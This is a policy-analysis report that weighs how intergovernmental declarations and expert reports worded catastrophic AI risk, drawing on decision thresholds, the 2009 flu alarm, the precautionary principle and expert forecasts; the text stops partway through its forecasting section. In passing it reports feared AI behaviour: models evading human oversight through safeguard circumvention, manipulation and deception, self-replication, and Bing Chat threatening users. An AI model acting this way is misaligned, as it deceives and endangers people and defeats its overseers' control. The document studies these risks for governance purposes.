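# Was cautious wording on catastrophic AI risk in intergovernmental texts appropriate?

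## What the texts say about catastrophic risk

Since 2019, groups of governments have published many texts on artificial intelligence (AI), including declarations, principles, a code of conduct, resolutions, and expert reports that they or the United Nations commissioned. Nearly all deal with harms that are already visible, such as biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation. Some also touch on catastrophic risk, the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting social collapse or worse. People who worry about such harm mostly have in mind AI that helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, AI that carries out large cyberattacks, and loss of control, where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. They worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

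The intergovernmental texts tend to describe catastrophic AI risk in weak or conditional terms, and several omit it. Some readers think this restraint suited the evidence and kept many countries in the talks. Others think it left the most dangerous systems without rules and falsely reassured the public. Judging between these views requires reading the actual wording, which varies considerably more than the word "cautious" suggests.

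### Who wrote them, and in what capacity

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market economies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. In November 2024 it published *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, a paper that drew on a group of outside experts. The Group of Seven (G7) agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part.

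The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on AI in March 2024 and the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology, that September. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, convened by the Secretary-General, published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*.

The remaining texts come from a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. According to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, the February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South.

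Governments negotiated the wording of most of these texts. They usually aim for consensus, with officials revising a draft until no participant objects, so any participant can have a phrase removed. An omission is therefore weak evidence about what most of the drafters believed, because one delegation may have struck the phrase or nobody may have proposed it.

Unlike diplomats negotiating a communiqué, the people who write an expert report speak for themselves, even when a government or the UN commissioned it. The Advisory Body's members served in a personal capacity, and its terms of reference gave no government a veto over the wording. Its final report represents what the members call a majority consensus, which no member had to endorse on every point. Under those terms, however, members were to come from governments and companies as well as universities and civil society, and the Body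 was to respect national prerogatives. Its members included Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Abeba Birhane, who is known for auditing racist and sexist material in AI training data. Any paragraph about extinction had to be acceptable to most of this varied group. Even so, the members chose the words themselves, so it is fairer to hold them responsible for the wording than it would be to hold a diplomat responsible for the wording of a communiqué.

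None of the texts is legally binding. A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that join it, whereas a declaration or code creates political commitments at most. The G7 described the Hiroshima Code as "voluntary guidance". CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi text as a set of voluntary principles. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records the member states' vote to endorse the Paris statement as approval of an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. Binding law appears in these documents mainly through references to other agreements. For example, the ministers who met in Seoul affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

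Acknowledging catastrophic risk in a nonbinding declaration does not require any government to act, so a government that wanted the acknowledgement removed could hardly object that it created legal obligations. For the same reason, including it shows little about what the governments behind the declaration were prepared to do.

### The strongest wording in each text

The best-known sentence on catastrophic risk comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published in 2023. It reads, in part, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and attributes that potential harm to the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the declaration, as did the European Union. The declaration also refers to "unintended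 issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

The declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm is strong for a document of this type but lacks detail. The declaration does not define "catastrophic", estimate likelihood or give a date. On the specific risks of frontier AI, the signatories resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

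The OECD Principles contain nothing comparable. They present safety as a property of a well-made product, saying that AI systems should function appropriately throughout their life, including under foreseeable misuse, and should not pose unreasonable safety risks. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves in undesired ways. This is relevant to loss of control, but it also covers ordinary malfunctions, such as a faulty warehouse robot. The expert-led OECD paper of November 2024 goes much further than the governments' principles. Its ten priority risks include disasters in critical systems and harm from AI whose developers have failed to align its objectives with human preferences.

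The UN's negotiated texts approach catastrophic risk in terms of development. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (Resolution 78/265) presents the danger largely as lost progress, since badly designed or maliciously used AI could set back development goals and human rights. Leaders at Seoul later credited the resolution with solidifying a global understanding that AI systems need safeguards (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The Global Digital Compact's contribution on risk is a commitment by governments to create an international scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities. The panel published findings in 2026.

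The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) opened by noting that, in line with earlier summits, it covered only civil uses of AI, so it excluded any dangers from military AI. The signatories' most definite commitment on risk concerned the integrity of information. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration* that the summit sidelined discussion of AI risks.

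The New Delhi declaration rests on seven pillars. Bhavsar (2026), in *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI*, describes them as covering access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science, social empowerment and human capital. That description does not mention catastrophic risk. The preamble, which NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reprints, says that today's choices shape the world that "future generations will inherit", which could equally be read as a hope or a warning.

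| Text | Date | Type | Strongest wording on severe risk (paraphrase where there are no quotation marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2024 | Negotiated | AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks |
| OECD paper on future AI risks | November 2024 | Expert report | Disasters in critical systems; harm from misaligned objectives |
| Hiroshima Code | October 2023 | Negotiated | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks"; models that are "self-replicating" |
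| General Assembly resolution 78/265 | March 2024 | Negotiated | Improper or malicious AI could hinder sustainable development |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Negotiated | A scientific panel should assess AI's risks |
| UN AI Advisory Body, interim report | December 2023 | Expert report | "an existential threat to humanity" |
| UN AI Advisory Body, final report | September 2024 | Expert report | "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems"; "even extinction" |
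| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Negotiated | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | Negotiated | "the broad range of risks from AI" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Negotiated | "severe risks", including a capability "to evade human oversight" |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Negotiated | Risks to the integrity of information |
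| New Delhi declaration, as Bhavsar describes it | February 2026 | Negotiated | A pillar on secure and trusted systems |

The table makes some entries look stronger than they are. The Advisory Body's final report includes the phrase "even extinction", but as a fear that other people described to the Body. The interim report uses "existential threat" in a sentence that partly qualifies the claim. Readers need to see the hedging around a phrase to judge how far its authors endorsed it.

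### Four ways to hedge

In this report, hedged language means wording that states a risk more weakly than its author could have. Authors can hedge by leaving the risk out, qualifying it, considering only the near future, or postponing the matter.

On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which refers to "the broad range of risks from AI" but names no severe risk. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which describes severe risks in some detail. Every signatory of the declaration also backed the ministers' statement, so the omission cannot have come from one that refused to acknowledge such risks at all. More likely the leaders wanted a short political text and left the detail to their ministers. Anyone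 who read only the declaration, which had the more senior signatories, would have learned nothing about weapons or loss of control.

A subtler omission occurs in the Advisory Body's final report, where no entry in the list of risks is a catastrophe as such. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems appear at the end of an entry on the physical and mental integrity of individuals, which also covers loneliness, autonomous cars and medical diagnostics. The Body sorted risks by who is vulnerable to them, under the headings of individuals, politics and society, economy, and environment, because it considered a complete list of AI's dangers "a fool's errand". This approach helps a policymaker who wants to know whom to protect, but it has no natural place for a harm that would fall on everyone at once.

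The best example of qualification is a sentence in the interim report. The Body noted "concern about uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", including the possibility that it could threaten humanity's existence, but did not say who was concerned. It then added in brackets that there were debates over "whether and how to assess such threats".

Yet the bracketed qualifier was accurate. Experts did disagree about how to assess such threats, and hiding the disagreement would have made the report worse. Two paragraphs later, the Body also wrote that scientific uncertainty "should not lead to governance paralysis", citing the precautionary principle from environmental policy. A qualifier is justified when it describes the state of knowledge, as "potential" does in the Bletchley sentence. The phrase "as appropriate", which recurs throughout these documents, is harder to defend because it gives the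 reader no information about the risk.

The Advisory Body's final report is an example of a text with a short time horizon. In paragraphs lxiv to lxvi of the executive summary, the members said that during their consultations they met people who expected boundless benefits from AI and others wary of "division and unemployment, and even extinction". A footnote refers to the one-sentence statement on extinction risk released in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The members wrote that they "do not know whether the utopian or dystopian future is more likely", and they confined the report to "near-term opportunities and risks, based on science and grounded in fact".

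The members candidly admit that they don't know which future is likelier, and nobody in 2024 could claim to know better. But this doesn't justify restricting the discussion to the near term, because not knowing is as good a reason to examine both futures as to set both aside. The phrase "grounded in fact" also suggests that concern about the longer term lacks such grounding, and the members offer no argument for that in these paragraphs. Similarly, pairing extinction with boundless plenty as two "extremes" makes the members' own position seem sensible and moderate before they have weighed either claim.

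The Body used the same horizon when it gathered evidence. In May 2024 its supporting office surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries and asked how concerned they were that various harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned about AI harms overall. Fewer than half were as concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, the category that included loss of human control. Because the question covered only 18 months, the answers do not show what the experts expected over ten years and cannot by themselves justify a near-term focus.

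In the closing pages of the same report, the Body hedged by postponing the question of an international AI agency. It did not recommend one, but wrote that if the risks of AI grew more serious and more concentrated, it "might become necessary" for states to consider a stronger institution. One possible threshold was the prospect that someone was developing "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems". The interim report had used those adjectives to describe a present concern, but here they describe a condition for a later discussion. The summary is also softer than the main text on this point: if risks became more acute, the members' calculations "may change" in paragraph lxvi but "will change" in paragraph 192.

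The passage is odd because the Body recognized the problem with it. Given the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI systems, it wrote, waiting for a threat to emerge might mean that "any response will come too late". Later writers call this the evidence dilemma, in which proof strong enough to justify action may arrive after action has stopped being useful. The Body proposed a "watching brief", under which experts would look out for emerging threats and states would decide whether to begin a formal process. This is a substantive proposal, but it leaves open who would declare that a threshold had been crossed.

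The ministers at Seoul also postponed a hard question, the level at which the risk from a frontier model becomes severe without mitigation, but they set a deadline. They planned to develop proposals before the Paris summit in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) presented this as work for "the coming months". A reader could therefore check at the time of the summit whether the proposals existed, whereas a promise to reconsider if risks become more acute sets no date for such a check.

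### Mild in tone, specific in content

The Hiroshima Code is hard to place among these hedges because its tone is as gentle as anything in the table, but the risks it lists are specific. The G7 addressed it to organisations that develop advanced AI, left each jurisdiction free to implement it in its own way, and had the organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The list begins with the ways AI can lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including for non-state actors. It continues with offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and with the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. It then covers the risks of models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. The last entry is the risk of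 an event setting off a chain reaction "that could affect up to an entire city".

Near the start of the document, the G7 says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, and calls such systems "not acceptable". This prohibition is blunt for a voluntary document, although the G7 did not define "substantial".

The code appeared on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. All seven G7 countries and the EU were also parties to the Bletchley Declaration. Within one week, the same governments endorsed the declaration, which uses the word "catastrophic" but describes few mechanisms, and the code, which describes several mechanisms without using the word. The difference is hard to explain by a change in what they believed, but the two documents had different readers. A company can test whether its model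 will copy itself to another computer or give useful help with a pathogen, but it can't act on "catastrophic harm" until someone breaks the phrase into specific parts. A minister or a journalist can understand "catastrophic" more easily than "self-replicating", which is clear only to someone who knows why researchers fear an AI system that can copy itself beyond its operators' reach.

At least one outlet read more into the code than its wording supports. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* called the code a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence as nuclear war does. The G7 listed ways great harm might come about, but the largest scale it named was a city, an entire field of activity or a community, and it described the effects only as "considerable". The loss of a city would be catastrophic but well short of extinction. The leaders'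 own statement welcoming the code also gives little support to Information Age's reading, since in it the G7 (2023) wrote in general terms of "the need to manage risks".

The Seoul Ministerial Statement combines the two approaches better than any other negotiated text in the group. The ministers themselves recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. They recognised the same of a model with a capability or propensity to "evade human oversight, including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception", or to replicate and adapt without human permission. That is a fair description of loss of control and is more exact than anything in the Bletchley text. The ministers qualified it with "could" and asked for more empirical data on highly agentic systems, which pursue tasks with little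 supervision. In the same sentence they acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such systems, so they were not asking for data as a substitute for action.

The Advisory Body was firmer about autonomous weapons, using almost imperative language in its final report. The members considered it "essential to identify clear red lines", stated that no one should automate decisions to kill, and urged states to complete a treaty by 2026. They counted 120 member states that already supported such a treaty. The experts wrote most firmly where a political majority already existed. Their caution was about uncontrollable AI, on which there was no such majority.

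## How to judge a warning made under uncertainty

The Advisory Body wrote cautiously about uncontrollable AI at a time when experts disagreed about the risk. People who call such caution appropriate may mean that the drafters reported the evidence accurately, including how uncertain it was. They may instead mean that the wording suited the mandate governments had given the body, or that the drafters had good reason to expect this wording to have better consequences than a stronger version.

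A text can suit its mandate without covering all the evidence, and it can be accurate without being politically useful. General Assembly resolution 78/265 was about AI for sustainable development, so a page on extinction would have been out of place whatever the evidence. That is a fair defence of the omission, but the resolution is still not a full account of the evidence and shouldn't be cited as one. At a summit, an accurate sentence about loss of control might drive away half the delegations, while an exaggerated one might help get a useful treaty signed. The exaggerated sentence would still be inaccurate, and governments that discovered this would have reason to trust the next text less.

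How much each of the three questions matters also depends on who is writing. Experts who write a report should put accuracy first, because people read it to learn what experts think. Diplomats choose what governments will say jointly, so they can reasonably give more weight to mandate and consequences.

### What later events can show

If a panel puts the chance of a disaster at 5% and no disaster comes, the panel may still have been right, since no disaster follows a sound 5% estimate 19 times in 20. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story posted on an online forum, the villagers miss this when they find no wolf, decide that the boy's probabilities were wrong and call him an alarmist. Roulston and Smith (2004) argue formally in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, a paper on weather warnings, that even perfect probability forecasts would produce "false" alarms. Nobody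 can therefore judge a single forecast by a single outcome.

The same holds if the disaster happens. If an AI system caused mass deaths next year, that would not prove the Bletchley governments were wrong to write of "potential" harm in 2023. That would depend on what they could have known then.

Later events provide some evidence about the quality of a forecast. If one forecaster gave an event a 1% chance and another gave it 20%, its occurrence favours the second by a factor of twenty, though it proves neither of them right. Weather services issue enough forecasts to also check whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. Neither method works well for the intergovernmental texts, whose drafters gave no probabilities and had no series of past AI catastrophes to learn from. Later events are more useful as a reason to re-examine the evidence available at the time, as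 when an accident inquiry may find a memo that managers had already received.

### The threshold for warning

Whether a warning is likely to do more good than harm depends on the probability p that the risk is real, the harm F that a needless warning would do, the loss M if the risk is real, and the share e of that loss that a warning would avert.

If the drafters stay silent, the expected loss is pM. If they warn, there is a probability of 1 − p that the warning was needless and costs F. There is a probability of p that the risk was real, in which case the warning reduces the loss to (1 − e)M. Warning is therefore the better choice when

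(1 − p)F + p(1 − e)M < pM.

Subtracting p(1 − e)M from both sides leaves (1 − p)F < peM. Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

**p > F / (F + eM)**

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Setting B to eM and H to F gives the threshold for warnings, where e is the effectiveness of the warning and corresponds to the effectiveness of the drug.

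The numbers in the table below are invented and only illustrate the formula. The last column covers a variant in which the drafters bear the downside of warning whether or not the risk is real, so the threshold becomes F / (eM).

| Invented case | F | M | e | Threshold if only a needless warning costs F | Threshold if every warning costs F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning averts the whole loss | 1 | 50 | 1 | about 2% | 2% |
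| The warning averts a fiftieth of the loss | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 50% | 100% |
| The warning averts a fiftieth of the loss but is cheap | 0.02 | 50 | 0.02 | about 2% | 2% |
| The warning averts the whole loss but is expensive | 10 | 50 | 1 | about 17% | 20% |

Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, which is within the range of published expert estimates, should want a warning in the first row. They should not want one in the second, where the costs and stakes are the same but the warning would change almost nothing. So two people can agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about the wording of a declaration, if one of them thinks governments and companies would act on it and the other doesn't.

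The third row complicates this, because much of the cost of a needless warning comes from what people do in response, such as delaying a useful product or spending money on defences. If hardly anyone responds, that part of the cost mostly disappears too, and the threshold falls back to 2%. So a diplomat can't consistently argue both that a warning would be futile and that it would ruin the industry. Even if a warning is ignored, getting it into the text can still require concessions elsewhere or lose signatures, and some credibility can be lost.

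The variant in the last column comes from weather forecasting. Roulston and Smith put the cost of the villagers' response in the fable at $60, for six people who each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, and the cost of losing three sheep at $600. The villagers pay the $60 whether or not they find a wolf, so the boy should call them whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. Under that rule, the villagers would still benefit from answering his calls even if as many as nine in ten were false alarms. A writer on the Substack blog worldspiritsockpuppet applies the same logic to a loss a hundred times worse than a false alarm, which would justify up to 99 false alarms. The writer also notes that people have asked whether AI safety advocates "cried wolf" over an earlier GPT model.

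### Limits of the calculation

The formula is only as reliable as its inputs, and for AI catastrophe nobody agrees on p. M is even more difficult, because some people would count only the deaths of people now alive, while others would add all the generations that extinction would prevent. With F at 1 and M at a million, even a warning that averted a fiftieth of the loss would be worth giving at a probability of about 1 in 20,000. People who accept so large a value for M have almost no further need to argue about p or e. The formula cannot settle their dispute with people who reject that value, because those people will think the calculation is rigged.

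Decision-makers may also weigh the two kinds of error differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for patients who mind the harms of treatment more than equivalent harms from the disease, which raises the threshold in proportion. Similarly, a government that badly needs economic growth might give more weight to a needless scare than a rich country would. In the table, raising F from 1 to 10 raises the threshold from 2% to 17%. Better evidence would not remove such a difference, because it is a disagreement about values.

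The formula is also limited because it treats warning as a yes-or-no choice. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as linking evidence, which comes in degrees, to a decision to act or not. A doctor either prescribes the drug or doesn't, but people drafting a declaration can write that a risk is possible, that some experts fear it, that it needs study, or that governments must act now. Each wording has different drawbacks and effects, and so its own threshold. The effects also depend on how readers interpret a hedge.

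There are also reasons to tell people about a danger besides averting it. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* extends the idea of a decision threshold to telling patients that they have an untreatable disease. In that case e, as used here, is zero, yet most patients would want to know. An expert report should therefore be accurate whether or not anyone will act on it. A low e may be a reason to leave an alarm out of a summit declaration, but it does not justify experts stating the risk as lower than they believe it is.

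Repeated false alarms can also make people ignore the next warning. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre, reports that a single false alarm usually does little damage if the public understands why it happened. But warnings about hazards with a high rate of false alarms become less effective over time.

In Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who act on warnings rises with the probability threshold for issuing one, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. When responding costs 1% of the potential loss, the usual rule would put the threshold at 1%. With listeners moderately impatient with false alarms and fairly frequent confident forecasts, the best threshold rose to about 30%, and using it cut expected costs by more than half. This is a reasonable argument for holding back, but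 the saving fell below 5% when confident forecasts were rare and listeners were very impatient, because such listeners act only on near-certain forecasts and hardly ever receive one. Catastrophic AI risk looks more like this second case, so drafters who protect their credibility by waiting until the danger is almost certain may reach that certainty too late or never.

Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to state the probability and let listeners decide. Forecasters then don't have to guess the listeners' costs and tolerance for false alarms, as they do when they say only "warning" or "no warning". *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports that in earlier studies people decided better with quantitative measures of risk than with a single best guess, though not as well as they could have. For AI, an honest probability would have to be a wide range with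 the disagreement spelled out, but even that would give a minister more information than the word "potential".

### A costly alarm: influenza in 2009

On 11 June 2009 Margaret Chan, then Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), announced that a new H1N1 influenza virus had started a pandemic. The pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and a year later the WHO had to defend raising the alarm. The medical journal BMJ and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe both published critical reports on 4 June 2010. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Spins New Defence Of Its Swine Flu Response* (2010), critics charged that the WHO had overstated the problem to the benefit of drug companies and had quietly changed its definition of a pandemic.

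Fiona Godlee of the BMJ called the anonymity around the decisions "unprecedented" and "egregious", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010). She admitted that some of her editorial's figures for manufacturers' vaccine earnings were too high, but said no one doubted that the sum was large.

WHO replied to its critics in *The international response to the influenza pandemic* (2010), arguing that the new virus had reached virtually every country and differed from seasonal influenza in ways that met the criteria for a pandemic. The critics had often cited a 2003 WHO document that associated an influenza pandemic with "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". CIDRAP's *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* reported WHO's answer that this phrase described what might happen if the far deadlier H5N1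 bird flu began to spread easily among people, and had never been a formal definition. WHO also said that nobody had found evidence that it declared the pandemic to enrich drug companies. In *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ*, Chan pointed out that on the day of the announcement she had drawn attention to the small number of deaths worldwide. She had proposed an independent review in January 2010, and in March 2011 WHO (2011) responded to the review committee's 15 preliminary recommendations.

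The WHO has a good defence on accuracy, because the virus had spread as widely as Chan said and she did not hide how few people had died. But many people think "pandemic" implies deadliness, and the 2003 document had encouraged them to, so a correct announcement could still mislead. Godlee's complaint about anonymity would stand even if the announcement had been entirely accurate. Whether the alarm was a mistake depends on how likely a severe pandemic looked in June 2009 and on what preparation would have achieved, so the mild outcome doesn't show that it was one.

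The episode does show that F can be large, since governments spent heavily on vaccines and the dispute put the WHO's reputation at risk. But the alarm was expensive partly because governments acted on it, and that same response would have made it valuable against a deadlier virus. A sentence in a non-binding AI declaration does not trigger comparable spending. Anyone who cites 2009 as a reason for restraint at an AI summit needs to say which of those harms the sentence would have caused.

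### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which the Advisory Body cited in its interim report, lets people argue for action without first agreeing on the probability p. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which states that when environmental harm could be serious or irreversible, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off cost-effective preventive measures.

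Principle 15 is narrower than "better safe than sorry". A government may not delay action merely because the science is incomplete, but it may still reject a measure that costs too much for what it achieves. In the formula, this means a government may not wait until p is close to 1, but the principle doesn't specify how high p must be to justify action.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction. Druzin signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on that risk, but the argument rests on treaties and court rulings. They first claim that precaution has spread from environmental treaties into law on public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and is now a general principle of international law. They then say that the alarm among AI experts is enough for the risk to count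 as a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

Druzin and colleagues then argue that precaution can require action as well as permit it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to the duty of due diligence, which applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Their last step relies on the right to life, which the UN Human Rights Committee reads as covering "reasonably foreseeable threats". In a case against Australia, the committee considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. Because states must protect life against private companies as well as their own officials, Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have to assess the risk from AI and regulate the firms that create it, but they leave the form of regulation open.

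The argument is weakest where it extends precaution from the environment to AI. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite much of the authority against this step. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that, in general international law, precaution applied only to the environment. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as shifting the burden of proof onto whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. Even the Human Rights Committee's endorsement of precaution concerned environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The argument is a serious case for extending the law, but drafters in 2023 or 2024 could reasonably have doubted that the law already applied precaution to AI.

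If the argument is right, though, it affects the wording of declarations. Druzin and colleagues cite a European Union ruling that requires authorities to act once they learn of serious scientific information about a possible health risk. A government that has signed a sentence about catastrophic harm would find it hard to claim later that it was unaware of the danger. The sentence could help to show that an existing obligation applied, though it would not create a new one. A cautious government lawyer might therefore want it removed.

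A more basic objection to precaution is that it gives no clear instruction. *Precautions & nature*, by the American legal scholar Sunstein (2008), counts at least twenty definitions and finds them incompatible. The mildest say only that uncertainty does not rule out regulation, while the strictest would ban an activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strict versions defeat themselves, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because each option carries some risk. Applied to AI, a strict rule would count against releasing a powerful model that might escape control, and equally against holding back a model that might speed up the search for new medicines.

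Critics also call the mild versions trivial, which completes the dilemma set out in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*. A rule against demanding certainty before taking precautions adds nothing if nobody demands it. But some people do. Sunstein cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that no step with economic costs should be taken until we are "sure" that global warming is a problem. For this reason, he considers the mild versions, including Principle 15, sensible. Druzin and colleagues note that he also allows stronger precaution against potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. That exception fits AI fairly well, but governments must still compare the dangers of acting with those of waiting.

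Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and stronger evidence still might justify regulation. Drafters who write that loss of control is possible, and that experts disagree about it, are asking for little more than research and public information. They need far less evidence to write this than a government would need to make AI developers apply for a licence.

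## Was the evidence too thin for a stronger warning?

Under Sunstein's approach, even fairly weak evidence can justify telling the public about a danger. Defenders of the cautious texts can reply that in 2023 and 2024 the evidence on catastrophic AI risk was even weaker than that. Nobody could point to a disaster that an AI system had caused by escaping human control. People who feared one relied on theory, expert opinion and a few early signs of misbehaviour.

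One of those signs appeared in February 2023, after Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web. It sometimes turned hostile and threatened users. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the episode as a warning about more powerful systems but concede that Bing Chat "could not directly harm anyone".

Expert opinion was more alarming. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said in 2023 that he put the probability of AI turning out catastrophically at 20%. In a survey of researchers at leading AI conferences that year, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures to support a halt to the most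 advanced AI development, so its selection probably leans towards alarming figures. The survey question also assumed that AI able to outperform humans at every task already existed, and most respondents still put the chance below 10%.

Politicians who opposed regulation pointed out that experts' fears went beyond what anyone had observed. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to the state's governor to oppose an AI safety bill, saying there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The Advisory Body similarly confined itself that year to risks "grounded in fact".

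### Probabilities without a method

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes the most thorough argument for discounting expert opinion. They start from the principle that a state should not limit anyone's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain where it came from. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would immediately burden people who benefit from those models, to prevent a harm that may never happen.

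A forecaster can justify a probability by counting how often similar things have happened, as car insurers do with past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI has no comparable record. Forecasters have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

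A model of how an event comes about can sometimes replace a record of past cases. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid destroying a civilisation, though nobody has seen it happen. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No one has a similar model of how AI technology and its governance will develop.

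Without a record or a model, the forecaster has only judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and people with a strong record of forecasting other events spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind. It produced these estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

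| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade others. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the written reasons and concluded that the forecasters were mostly speculating the way anyone might.

Forecasters' records on other questions don't show whose estimates of very small risks to trust. Suppose that two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports anything below 1% as 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. The question is how many forecasts it would take to show that F is the better forecaster.

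Only a fraction ε of the events fall below the floor. If a judge scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, G's expected loss on each of those events is of order ε. Averaged over all events, G is therefore behind by something of order ε². The scores also vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). The judge can see G's fault only when this is much smaller than ε², and that requires

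**N of order 1/ε⁴**

With ε at 0.01, this comes to about a hundred million forecasts. The Brier score, another common method, squares the errors. Under it, the gap shrinks to order ε³ and the judge needs about a trillion forecasts, more than any forecaster will ever make.

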